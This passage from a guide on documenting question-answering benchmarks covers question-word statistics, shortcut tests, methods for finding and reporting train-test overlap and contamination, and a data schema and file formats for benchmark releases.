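Vocabulary size once affected how large a model had to be. Older systems stored a separate list of numbers, often 300 of them, for each word they knew. At that length, SQuAD's 87,765 lemmas would require about 26 million numbers, and the 3.6 million lemmas in Natural Questions would require more than a billion. These systems treated any word outside their vocabulary as unknown. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, language models avoid this problem by splitting words into pieces that they can recombine. A model uses the same list of pieces for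 every dataset, so a dataset's vocabulary no longer affects memory and rarely rules out a method.

A vocabulary count still helps expose text that a program produced from templates. bAbI's 152 lemmas, for example, make it clear that the dataset does not test ordinary English. The count also helps with text written by language models, which more and more benchmarks contain, but the evidence there is less clear. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found less variety among the rare words of model-written text than of human text in all nine datasets it compared. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found higher type-token ratios in human texts but very similar frequency curves for single words, with a clearer gap for longer runs of words. Authors who generate passages or questions with a model should therefore compare them with human text of the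 same length, and count distinct runs of two or three words as well as single words.

Vocabulary is a poor measure of difficulty, at least for people. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) found almost no correlation (0.004) between human accuracy and average word frequency.

### Counting question words

The survey sorted questions by their first word into nine groups: "what", "when", "where", "which", "why", "how", "who" or "whose", yes/no questions, and "other". It counted a question as yes/no if it began with one of 13 words taken from BoolQ: "did", "do", "does", "is", "are", "was", "were", "have", "has", "can", "could", "will" and "would".

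Dzendzik and colleagues left out about 2.5 million fill-in-the-blank questions and almost 19 million database-style queries such as "sex or gender", which have no question word. These are the results for the remaining 6.8 million questions, with and without repeated ones:

| First word | All questions | Distinct questions |
|---|---|---|
| what | 22.5% | 24.3% |
| who, whose | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| how | 7.0% | 8.8% |
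| which | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| where | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| when | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| why | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| yes/no opener | 33.1% | 28.2% |
| other | 21.5% | 22.2% |

Both columns are useful. The first describes the questions that systems have to answer, and the second shows how varied the writing is.

The first-word rule misses questions such as "About how much does each box of folders weigh?" In HotpotQA, 42% of the questions fall under "other", including one that ends "that was formed by who?" When the survey searched whole questions for question words, the share of distinct questions with "what" rose from 24.3% to 26.6% and the share with "which" from 2.9% to 4.5%, while "other" fell from 22.2% to 16.7%. The share for "who" and "whose" fell very slightly, which suggests that a question with two question words was counted only once. A paper that searches the whole question should therefore state which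 word takes priority. It should also check for question words used in other ways, such as "when" in "What are the students doing when Mark and Nora drive up?"

The list of yes/no openers also lacks "am", "should", "had" and "may", so it misses one of the survey's own examples, "Am I able to claim the new State Pension?" Every question in PubMedQA has the answer yes, no or maybe, but the list matches only 64.1% of them. It can also match questions that are not yes/no questions, such as "Is the animal a sheep or a goat?" If the dataset has reference answers, it's more reliable to count the questions whose answer is yes or no, and to use the openers only as a check.

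One large dataset can dominate a table that pools several. In the survey, 33% of questions are yes/no questions, but about 65% of those come from emrQA, a dataset of nearly two million generated questions about clinical records. Without emrQA, the share would be 16%, and in the median dataset it is only 1.9%. Authors who combine several sources should give a row for each.

For a single dataset, a table of this kind might look as follows for the invented test split:

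| First word | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| what | 4,310 | 43.1% |
| which | 1,840 | 18.4% |
| who, whose | 960 | 9.6% |
| how many, how much, how old | 610 | 6.1% |
| how (other) | 420 | 4.2% |
| when | 380 | 3.8% |
| where | 350 | 3.5% |
| why | 290 | 2.9% |
| other | 840 | 8.4% |

"How many" and "how much" have their own row because the answer is a number, while the answer to most other "how" questions is a manner or a method.

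### What question words reveal and miss

The table shows which kinds of question are rare in a dataset. Only 1.5% of all questions in the survey begin with "why", so a system can do well on most of the datasets without explaining anything. The main exception is CosmosQA, which has questions about everyday situations in blogs, 34.2% of them beginning with "why". In other datasets, one kind of answer is especially common. In DROP, 60.4% of the questions ask how many, how much or how old, and in DuoRC, which is about films, 39.5% ask who. A high score on DuoRC may therefore be weak evidence that a system can find dates or reasons.

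Counting question words does little to measure how hard the questions are. "What team did Rivera play for in Super Bowl XX?" requires finding one phrase in a passage, while another "what" question may require combining facts from several sentences. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, labelled samples of questions by hand for the skills they required. Matching words was enough to answer 59% of the valid SQuAD questions in an easy group and 22% of those in a hard group, a difference that a count of first words would not show.

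Comparing the first words of yes/no questions with their answers is useful because it shows how well the first word alone predicts the answer. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions begin with "can" and 300 of these have the answer "yes", while the other 600 begin with "is" and 210 of these have the answer "yes". A program that always answers "yes" scores 51%. A program that uses only the first word, answering "yes" to "can" and "no" to "is", scores 69%.

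### Answering from the first few words

A question word alone can reveal the answer. One SQuAD question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains only one date, so "when" is enough to find the answer.

Sugawara and colleagues tested how common this is in 12 datasets. They gave a system the whole passage but only the first one, two or four words of the question. They used the first words rather than picking out question words because some prompts have none (MS MARCO, for example, includes search queries). The table shows F1 for the first three datasets and accuracy for the others.

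| Dataset | Full question | First four words | First two words | First word | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 | – |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 | – |
| QAngaroo WikiHop | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 | – |
| RACE | 42.7 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 36.4 | 25.0 |
| MCScript | 75.5 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 50.0 |
| MCTest | 34.3 | 36.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 25.0 |

A system given only four words of each question, about a third of the average length, reached more than half of its full score on SQuAD and nearly four fifths on NewsQA. In WikiHop, the first "word" of a question is a database property such as "country_of_citizenship", and adding the name that follows barely improved the system's score.

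The multiple-choice results need a different explanation, because all the options usually fit the question word. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that the wrong options occurred less often in the passage than the right one, or not at all. Running the model without the question would separate this clue from the effect of the question's first word.

The systems in these tests date from 2017 and are weak by current standards. On MCTest, the system did slightly better with one word than with the full question, probably because of the system more than the dataset. A stronger model may use the full question better, but it may also be better at guessing the rest of a truncated question. The old percentages therefore can't be used to predict how today's models would do, and dataset authors need to run the test with a current model.

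The test requires only one or two extra runs. For the invented test split, a paper might report: "Model A answers 91% of the questions correctly. It scores 44% when given only the first two words of each question and 39% when given no question. Guessing would score 25%." In this example, most of the shortcut lies in the passages and options, so rewriting the questions would not remove it.

Sugawara and colleagues warn that deleting every question a model can answer this way may introduce new biases. They recommend watching for shortcuts while writing the questions. An author can add a second date to a passage, or choose a passage that already has several, so that the word "when" alone does not identify the answer.

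### Other languages and other kinds of prompt

The survey's rule for English doesn't transfer directly to other languages. Chinese and Japanese usually leave the question word where the answer would go, so a script has to search the whole sentence. Chinese often marks a yes/no question with the particle "ma" at the end, while Polish puts "czy" at the beginning. In Spanish, a yes/no question may have the same words in the same order as a statement. For each language, someone who knows it well should write the list of question words and check the results on a few hundred questions.

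A multilingual benchmark can count answer types instead of question words. Types such as person, place, date, number, reason, and yes or no work in every language. Assigning them takes more judgement than counting words, so the paper should state who or what assigned them and how often two annotators agreed.

A paper can also report answer types for prompts that are not questions. In a fill-in-the-blank dataset, the answer type is the kind of word that is missing. For database queries, a script can count the properties, which would have exposed the problem with WikiHop. For instructions, the first verb ("write", "translate", "summarise") replaces the question word. The table should also include the verb's object, because otherwise "write a poem" and "write a sorting function" fall into the same row.

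Repository issues, as in SWE-bench Verified, are better described by a count of each type of change, such as bug fixes, new features and performance improvements, and by the number of files that the reference solution changes. Their opening words are almost uninformative, because one user starts with an error message and another with a greeting.

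## Finding and reporting overlap with other data

BoolQ shares about 3,000 questions, along with their passages, with Natural Questions. If a developer trains a system on Natural Questions and tests it on BoolQ, part of the score may come from questions the system has already seen. Dzendzik and colleagues list several more cases. SQuAD 2.0 is SQuAD with added questions that the passages do not answer, R³ builds entirely on DROP, and AmazonQA and AmazonYesNo share questions and passages that their creators processed slightly differently. The survey recommends reporting such overlap but does not explain how to find it.

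### Where to look, and for what

Overlap can occur in three places:

- *between a dataset's own splits*, when a test item also occurs in the training split;
- *with existing datasets*, when items come from, or coincide with, something already published;
- *with a model's training data*, which many papers call contamination.

Authors can measure how much a benchmark's splits overlap with each other and with published datasets, and the results are the same for every model. Overlap with a model's training data varies by model, and usually only the model's developer has the data to measure it.

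In all three places, the shared material may be a source, a passage, a question or an answer. For example, another dataset could share a source with the SQuAD item about precipitation by using a different paragraph of the same Wikipedia article, or share the passage by using the same paragraph with its own questions. It could share the question by asking "What causes precipitation to fall?" in the same or other words, or share the answer by asking an unrelated question whose answer is also "gravity".

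Overlap is most serious when a question and its answer appear in both datasets, because a system can score by repeating what it has memorised. A shared source often does little harm, but it can matter in a narrow field. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examines benchmarks drawn from one public cancer archive and models that read microscope images of tissue. Overlap was always higher by institution than by patient case, so removing shared patients still left images from the same institutions in both the training and benchmark data. The paper links this leakage to inflated benchmark scores.

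An overlap percentage depends on which dataset is the denominator. The 3,000 shared questions are 19% of BoolQ but less than 1% of Natural Questions. Reporting the number of shared items and the size of both datasets avoids the ambiguity.

A text search will not find overlap between a question and its translation, because the two have almost no words in common. According to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), 56% of the entries in its inventory of datasets and languages rely on translated content. Authors who translate items should record which original each one came from.

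### The search, step by step

The following order starts with the cheapest checks:

1. List every dataset and text collection that the items came from, with versions, and add the best-known datasets for the same task.
2. Normalise the text by putting it in lower case, removing punctuation and collapsing spaces. Keep the original beside it.
3. Look for exact matches, separately for passages, questions, and questions with their answers.
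4. Look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens.
5. Find near-copies by scoring how similar two texts are.
6. Find paraphrases with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.
7. Read a sample by hand, including pairs that just missed the threshold.

Authors should use these steps to compare their own splits with each other and with each dataset on the list. If the benchmark has hidden tests or reference solutions, they should search those files too.

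Exact matching alone misses paraphrases. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) studied three datasets with no exact duplicate questions and found that around 30% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training split.

### Scoring one pair of questions

In one example from Natural Questions, the test question is "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and the training question is "who does max voice in a goofy movie". The answer to both is Jason Marsden.

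Each question has eight words and therefore six runs of three words (trigrams). Four of these occur in both questions: "max voice in", "voice in a", "in a goofy" and "a goofy movie". So 67% of the test question's trigrams also occur in the training question.

*Jaccard similarity* takes both texts into account. It divides the number of elements that two sets share by the number of distinct elements in the two together:

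J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The questions share seven of their nine distinct words, so their word similarity is 7/9 = 0.78. Their trigram similarity is 4/8 = 0.50.

The two questions share at most six words in a row, so a search for runs of seven or more would miss the overlap. Many researchers search for 13-grams, which cannot work here because both questions have fewer than 13 words. The average SQuAD question has only 11.4 tokens, so authors need to search for shorter runs or single words when they compare short questions. Long n-grams suit passages and task descriptions. *Tmax* (2026), for example, flags a training task if any 13-gram in its description also occurs in a benchmark task, and reports the percentage flagged for each pair of datasets.

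### Choosing a threshold

The table lists scores for eight pairs. The first five are real matches that Lewis and colleagues sampled at random. In each of the last three rows, the compared question is invented and has a different answer from the test question.

| Test question | Compared question | Same question? | Words | Trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| who plays max voice in a goofy movie | who does max voice in a goofy movie | yes | 0.78 | 0.50 |
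| where are the cones in the eye located | where are cone cells located in the eye | yes | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| when will the 2018 oscar nominations be announced | when are the oscar nominations for 2018 announced | yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| who has scored more goals in the premier league | most goals scored by a premier league player | yes | 0.31 | 0 |
| who led the conquest of the incas in south america | conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru | yes | 0.21 | 0 |
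| who plays max voice in a goofy movie | who plays roxanne voice in a goofy movie | no | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| when will the 2018 oscar nominations be announced | when will the 2019 oscar nominations be announced | no | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| who led the conquest of the incas in south america | who led the league in goals | no | 0.36 | 0.09 |

A threshold of 0.5 on word overlap finds three of the five copies and two false matches. Lowering it to 0.2 finds all five copies, but also all three false matches. A threshold of 0.4 on trigram overlap finds only one copy and no false matches. No setting separates the copies from the false matches, because changing one name or year makes a new question, while a paraphrase may change nearly every word.

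Lewis and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers first. For each test question, they collected up to 50 training questions with a similar answer, and annotators decided which ones had the same meaning as the test question. In the table, requiring the same answer removes all three false matches, so the threshold can be very low. This requirement helps less with yes/no questions, where about half of all pairs have the same answer.

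Authors can set a threshold for a whole dataset by checking samples from different score ranges. Suppose a search finds 1,000 pairs above 0.7 and 3,000 between 0.5 and 0.7. They read 100 pairs from each range and find 90 real copies in the upper range and 20 in the lower. That suggests about 900 copies in the whole upper range and 600 in the lower. A threshold of 0.7 would then find 60% of these 1,500 copies, with one false match in ten. A threshold of 0.5 would find them all, but 2,500 of its 4,000 matches would be false. The lower threshold is better if someone will read every match, but the higher one is safer if a script deletes matches automatically.

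Reading the matches also shows what kind of overlap they are. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked at n-grams that test sets shared with the Pile, a public training corpus. Some were leaked questions, but others were quotations from the news, standard legal phrases, or the alphabet. A rule that flags an item for any shared n-gram does not distinguish the leaked questions from the other matches.

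### Large collections

Checking each of 10,000 questions against a million others takes ten billion comparisons. *MinHash* avoids most of them. A hash function turns each n-gram in a text into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. With 128 hash functions, the share that give both texts the same smallest number estimates a similarity of 0.8 to within about 0.07.

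The program then sorts these numbers into groups and compares only texts that agree on at least one whole group. With *b* groups of *r* numbers, the chance that a pair gets that far is

1 − (1 − *J^r*)^*b*

With 16 groups of eight hash functions, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a 95% chance of being compared, but a pair at 0.5 has only a 6% chance. The two questions about *A Goofy Movie* have a trigram similarity of 0.50, so they would probably not be compared. A paper that used MinHash should state the n-gram length, the number of hash functions, the grouping and the threshold. When both collections are small, computing every similarity exactly is simpler and finds every pair above the threshold.

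### Paraphrases and what n-grams miss

An embedding model gives similar lists of numbers to texts with similar meanings, even when they share few words. *Cosine similarity* is the usual score for comparing two lists, and it is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. A high score means only that two texts are about similar things, so someone still has to check whether they ask the same question.

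In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used this method on the public training data of Olmo 3. They searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, then had a language model judge the closest matches. Among the pairs they sampled, almost none at the lowest similarities were real duplicates, compared with 60–85% of those with a similarity above 0.8.

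They then ran standard filters on the duplicates they had confirmed. The table shows the percentage each filter removed for two programming benchmarks, CodeForces (competition problems) and MBPP (short Python exercises).

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| MinHash at 0.8 or above, with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
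| All tested filters combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Their definition of a duplicate is broad, which partly explains the low percentages. A training text counts as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain another program that does the same job. Many programmers must have written such a function without seeing MBPP. By this definition, every MBPP problem has a duplicate in the Olmo data, as do 76% of the CodeForces problems. These figures show that the training data contain equivalent tasks, but they don't show that anyone copied the benchmark.

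Deliberately reworded test items also get past the filters. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found that existing detection methods missed test items with simple changes, and that a model with 13 billion parameters could reach very high scores by training on these altered items. The paper proposes using a language model to judge possible matches.

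If a language model judges the pairs, authors need to measure its errors. Spiesberger and colleagues checked their model against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs, but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates, and they ran a second, stronger model over the accepted pairs to reduce that rate.

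Small error rates matter when the judge checks many candidates per item. If it wrongly accepts 1% of pairs and checks 100 candidates per question, about 63% of questions with no duplicate will get at least one false match (1 − 0.99^100). The number of candidates also affects how many real duplicates the search finds. For 28.4% of CodeForces problems, the single closest match was a duplicate, while 76% had a duplicate among the closest 100 in each training dataset. A paper should therefore report the number of candidates checked per item along with the judge's error rates.

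### What repeated questions did to scores in 2020

Lewis and colleagues studied Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, three sets of factual questions that systems answer without being given a passage. Annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each. Two people labelled a sample of 100 and agreed 93% of the time.

| Dataset | Question also in training split | Answer also in training split |
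|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

In a sample of 100 repeated questions, 81 differed from the training version by only one or two words. The creators had split all three datasets at random by question, so two versions of a common question could easily end up in different splits. Splitting by article, as in SQuAD, keeps a passage and all its questions in the same split.

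The next table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions. Fusion-in-Decoder retrieves 100 documents before it answers, while T5-11B and BART use only what they learned in training. The nearest-neighbour system finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. The last column is estimated from the total score and the 32.5% share of repeated questions.

| System | All questions | Repeated questions | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated | Without repeated questions |
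|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 | about 42 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 | about 17 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | about 7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 | about 6 |

T5-11B has the best score on repeated questions, but it trails Fusion-in-Decoder by 15 points overall and by about 25 when those questions are removed. BART does no better overall than a system that can only look up answers from the training data.

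Memorisation probably does not explain the whole gap. Questions that several people have asked tend to be about well-known subjects, which may make them easier anyway. Lewis and colleagues similarly note that answers in the group with no overlap are less likely to be famous people or countries. Comparing matched and unmatched items therefore gives only a rough estimate of the effect of memorisation.

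### What training-data overlap does to scores now

An experiment can separate the effect of overlap from the difficulty of the questions. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems written as stories, into two halves. They trained three models on 10,000 examples each, including 500 reworded problems from one half. For comparison, they trained the same models on 10,000 clean examples.

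After ten passes through the data, the models trained on reworded problems scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean models on the half they had seen in reworded form, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. Training on problems from a benchmark can therefore raise scores on problems that have no copy in the training data, so leaving out the matched items may not remove the whole effect.

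The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. In a separate experiment with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewordings barely helped and sometimes lowered the score. The search of Olmo 3's data also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items, an error the developers have since fixed.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for leaked items without access to the training data. It tests four public base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants). Each model gets a few solved examples and one test question, and keeps writing past its answer. If it writes out another test item in full, with the reference answer, that item counts as leaked.

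ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, including a typing error in one of them. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

The paper then recalculates each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong:

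| Base model | Original average | Leaked items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

Counting leaked items as wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last, but this rule is harsh because the model might have solved some of them anyway. We can also leave those items out using the published figures. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE reproduced 427 of the 500 questions and got 71 of the other 73 right, or 97%, compared with 98.6% on the whole set. On GSM8K, it got about 86% of the remaining problems right, compared with 91% overall.

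Measured this way, the leak hardly changes ERNIE's scores. This may be too generous, because the model could have trained on items it didn't write out, and the MuSR experiment suggests that leaked items can help a model with the others. ERNIE solved all six of the remaining HumanEval problems, but the 95% interval for that score runs from 61% to 100%, so the result means very little. Papers should report the number of remaining items and the score on them, and can add the harsher figure as a lower bound.

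The matching rule also affects the leak rates. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems with stricter tests, yet ERNIE's leak rate is 6.1% on HumanEval+ and 96.3% on HumanEval. A match requires the exact reference solution, and ERNIE apparently learned HumanEval's original solutions. The rule can also produce false matches. All four models "leak" 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, but this benchmark consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model can produce one from the other.

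### Who can measure training-data overlap

A model's developer can compare its training data with a test set directly, and so can anyone else if the training data are public. Otherwise, outsiders have to infer overlap from the model's behaviour, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does. Zhang and colleagues describe other methods, which check how much probability a model assigns to the rarest words in a test item, or whether it assigns the items a higher probability in their published order than in other orders. These methods can reveal a leak but can't rule one out, partly because a developer could train a model not to reproduce its training data.

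Zhang and colleagues argue that any developer who publishes results on a public test set should also publish overlap figures or the training data. They checked the main models of 30 developers and found that nine developers met this standard as of September 2024. Four had open training data, and five had published overlap figures.

More recently, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its evaluations. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied the same criterion to 41 releases from 17 model families, and none met it.

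The counts of nine models and zero don't show a decline in reporting, because the two studies used different criteria. Zhang and colleagues set a minimum and gave full credit for open training data. Several developers had published figures for only some of the relevant benchmarks, and Islam and Zaman gave no credit for these. Their sample also includes 14 releases with substantial access to training data and code, or enough information for others to reproduce the training, and many of these would probably pass Zhang and colleagues' test. As of late 2026, outsiders can check a minority of models and have partial figures or none for most others.

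There is also no standard place to report overlap. *Evaluation Cards* has only a free-text field for it and calls a structured field the most important next addition.

Zhang and colleagues tried to get developers to use the same benchmarks and scripts. A few were interested, but most had little incentive to take part. Until that changes, a developer should at least state the matching method and which training stages the search covered. Leaked items can enter in the last stage as easily as in the first, and the ZebraLogic copies entered in the last.

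### What benchmark authors can do

Authors can search public text collections for their test items, although these collections are only a substitute for a model's real training data. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index for 46 terabytes of web text, with a website and an API that anyone can use. They cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted how many occurred in the collection. They labelled an item "clean" if fewer than 20% of its strings occurred there, "dirty" if at least 80% did, and "suspicious" otherwise.

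These are the percentages of dirty items for five benchmarks. DCLM is a filtered collection of web text that goes up to 2022, and the other two columns are for web crawls from early 2025.

| Benchmark | DCLM | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| MMLU | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| GSM8K | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| HumanEval | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

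The SQuAD figures are for passages from Wikipedia, so some overlap with web data is expected. For the other benchmarks, Xu and colleagues searched for the questions. They also used a language model to classify the dirty items. In DCLM, 82.6% of these had the correct answer next to them in the benchmark's own format, 10.9% had no answer, and 1% were false matches.

Measured overlap varies so much between crawls that a paper should name the exact crawl. It also depends on the method. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) entered 513 MMLU questions into a web search engine and flagged 13.8% of them. It flagged a question if the search results contained the answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-grams.

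A search that finds no overlap is weak evidence that a particular model has not seen the benchmark. HumanEval was almost absent from all three collections, but ERNIE reproduced nearly all of it. ERNIE may have learned it from a code repository, a dataset website or a newer crawl. Authors can also run the continuation test on a few open base models, which takes little computation for a small benchmark.

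Every item should also have the date its source appeared and the date someone wrote the question. Readers can then pick out the items that are new to a model, because it cannot have trained on text from after its training data end. Both dates matter because a new question may use an old source. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give the example of a private benchmark in clinical genetics that uses published case reports. The questions have never leaked, but a model may have trained on the case reports. They conclude that keeping test items private prevents only direct leaks.

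If items are dated, authors can compare a model's scores on old and new ones. Zhang and colleagues mention a well-known case in which GPT-4 solved all of ten programming problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Most gaps are smaller. Suppose a model scores 78% on 200 old questions and 66% on 200 new ones. The gap is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 9. The new questions may simply be harder, so authors can also test an older model that predates both sets. If that model scores 60% and 55%, the difficulty of the new questions accounts for about 5 of the 12 points. The remaining 7 points have a margin of error of around 13 if all four scores are independent, so 200 questions per group are too few to show whether those 7 points are more than chance.

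Another approach is to change existing items and see whether scores fall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment in which researchers slightly altered the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may also be harder, so the drop doesn't directly measure overlap.

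Authors can also add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text, to their files so that developers can search for it when they filter training data. This works only if developers search for the string, and people who copy the questions elsewhere often leave it out.

An agent may also find the answer during the test, which no search of training data will detect. For example, a coding task may include the repository's later history, with the official fix in it. Angulo and colleagues treat this kind of leak as a property of each run, because it depends on what the agent could reach and what it did. Benchmark authors can remove such files, but whoever runs the test has to check the logs.

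### A model overlap table

Authors who find overlap can delete the overlapping items, move them to the training split, or keep and mark them. Before release, it is usually best to delete test items that also occur in the training split. After release, it is better to mark them, because deleting them would mean that old scores can't be compared with new ones.

The table below shows how a paper could report overlap for the invented test split of 10,000 questions from the earlier sections. Model A scores 91.0% on the whole split.

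| Compared with | Shared material | Method and threshold | Items matched | Action | Score with them | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training split, version 1.0 | Question and answer | Same answer, word Jaccard ≥ 0.3, every match read by hand | 420 | Marked | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| SQuAD 1.1, public splits | Passage | At least 80% of 13-grams found | 600 (30 passages) | Marked | 91.0% | 90.8% |
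| Natural Questions 1.0, public splits | Question and answer | Same answer, word Jaccard ≥ 0.3, every match read by hand | 0 | None | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| DCLM web text | Question | At least 80% of 50-character strings found | 310 | Marked | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| All of the above | Any | As above | 1,250 | Marked | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| Model A's training data | Any | No access | Unknown | None | 91.0% | Unknown |

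The total of 1,250 is lower than the sum of the rows because 80 items matched in two searches. Model A gets 95.5% of the matched items right and 90.4% of the others. Because overlap affects each model differently, authors should give these scores for every model they test. Each record also needs a field listing the datasets it matched, so readers can repeat the calculation for new models.

The row for Natural Questions belongs in the table even though the search found no overlap, because otherwise readers can't tell whether anyone looked. In the last row, "unknown" is the accurate entry for most commercial models. Angulo and colleagues explicitly allow it in their disclosure form, and it is much more useful than a blank, which readers could take to mean there was no overlap.

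## Putting the data and its description into a consistent format

Two benchmarks can contain the same question and still need different code to read it. In SQuAD's layout, the question about precipitation looks roughly like this, with a shortened passage:

```json
{"context": "Precipitation is condensed water vapor that falls under gravity.",
 "qas": [{"id": "precip-1",
          "question": "What causes precipitation to fall?",
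          "answers": [{"text": "gravity", "answer_start": 56},
                      {"text": "under gravity", "answer_start": 50}]}]}
```

Another team might store the same item as one row of a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between its columns:

```
set,no,passage,query,gold,span
dev,17,Precipitation is condensed water vapor that falls under gravity.,What causes precipitation to fall?,gravity;under gravity,8-8;7-8
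```

A person can see that the two match, but a program needs a rule for each difference:

- *Field names.* "Context" and "passage" mean the same thing here, as do "question" and "query".
- *Answer positions.* The first file counts characters from zero and the second counts words from zero, so the user also needs to know the tokenizer.
- *Several valid answers.* The first file has a list. The second puts semicolons between answers, which fails as soon as an answer contains a semicolon.
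- *Missing answers.* An empty cell may mean that the passage doesn't contain the answer, that the authors are keeping it private, or that someone forgot it.
- *Split names.* One team's "dev" is another's "validation", and sometimes another's "test". *Synthetic Question Value Estimation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering* (2022) uses the original development sets of its datasets as test sets, because no test sets were available.
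- *Text encoding.* An "é" before the answer adds one to the position if a program counts bytes instead of characters. An emoji counts as one character in Python and two in JavaScript.

### A minimal schema

A *schema* is the fixed list of fields, with their types, that every record follows. For question answering, this one avoids the problems above and has room for the facts that earlier sections asked for:

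| Field | Type | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| item_id | text | Unique across all splits, and never reused |
| passage_id, source_id | text | The same for all items that share a passage or a source document |
| split | text | "train", "validation" or "test" |
| passage, question | text | Running text in UTF-8, not a list of tokens |
| options | list of text | Empty if the question has none |
| answers | list of text | All valid answers |
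| answer_starts | list of integers | Same order as the answers; null for an answer not copied from the passage |
| answer_status | text | "given", "not in passage" or "withheld" |
| source_date, question_date | date | When the source appeared and when someone wrote the question |
| input_chars | integer | Length of the full input in characters |
| overlaps | list of text | Datasets in which a search found the item |

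An arbitrary label such as "precip-1" is a better identifier than a row number or a value computed from the text. Deleting one item changes the row number of every item after it, and correcting a typing error changes a value computed from the text. If a correction changes the meaning of the question, the item should get a new identifier, because scores on the old and new versions are not comparable.

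Authors should convert the text to one Unicode form before calculating positions, because the conversion can shift them. They should count positions in Unicode code points, starting from zero. A script can then check that each answer occurs at its stated position. In the example, the seven characters starting at position 56 should spell "gravity".

Software can check the other rules too. With tidyverse's *data-dict*, authors describe their tables in a short text file, and a program tests the data against the stated types, unique keys and links between tables. *data-dict* is still an early preview, but a few lines of Python can run the same checks on a single benchmark.

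### JSON Lines, CSV or Parquet

Data with the same schema can be stored in several file formats. *JSON Lines* has one JSON record per line. *Parquet* is a binary format that stores a table column by column, along with each column's type.

| | JSON Lines | CSV | Parquet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, such as several answers | Yes | Only by a private convention | Yes |
| Column types in the file | Partly | No | Yes |
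| Difference between missing and empty text | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Readable in a text editor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Easy to compare two versions line by line | Yes | Not if passages contain line breaks | No |

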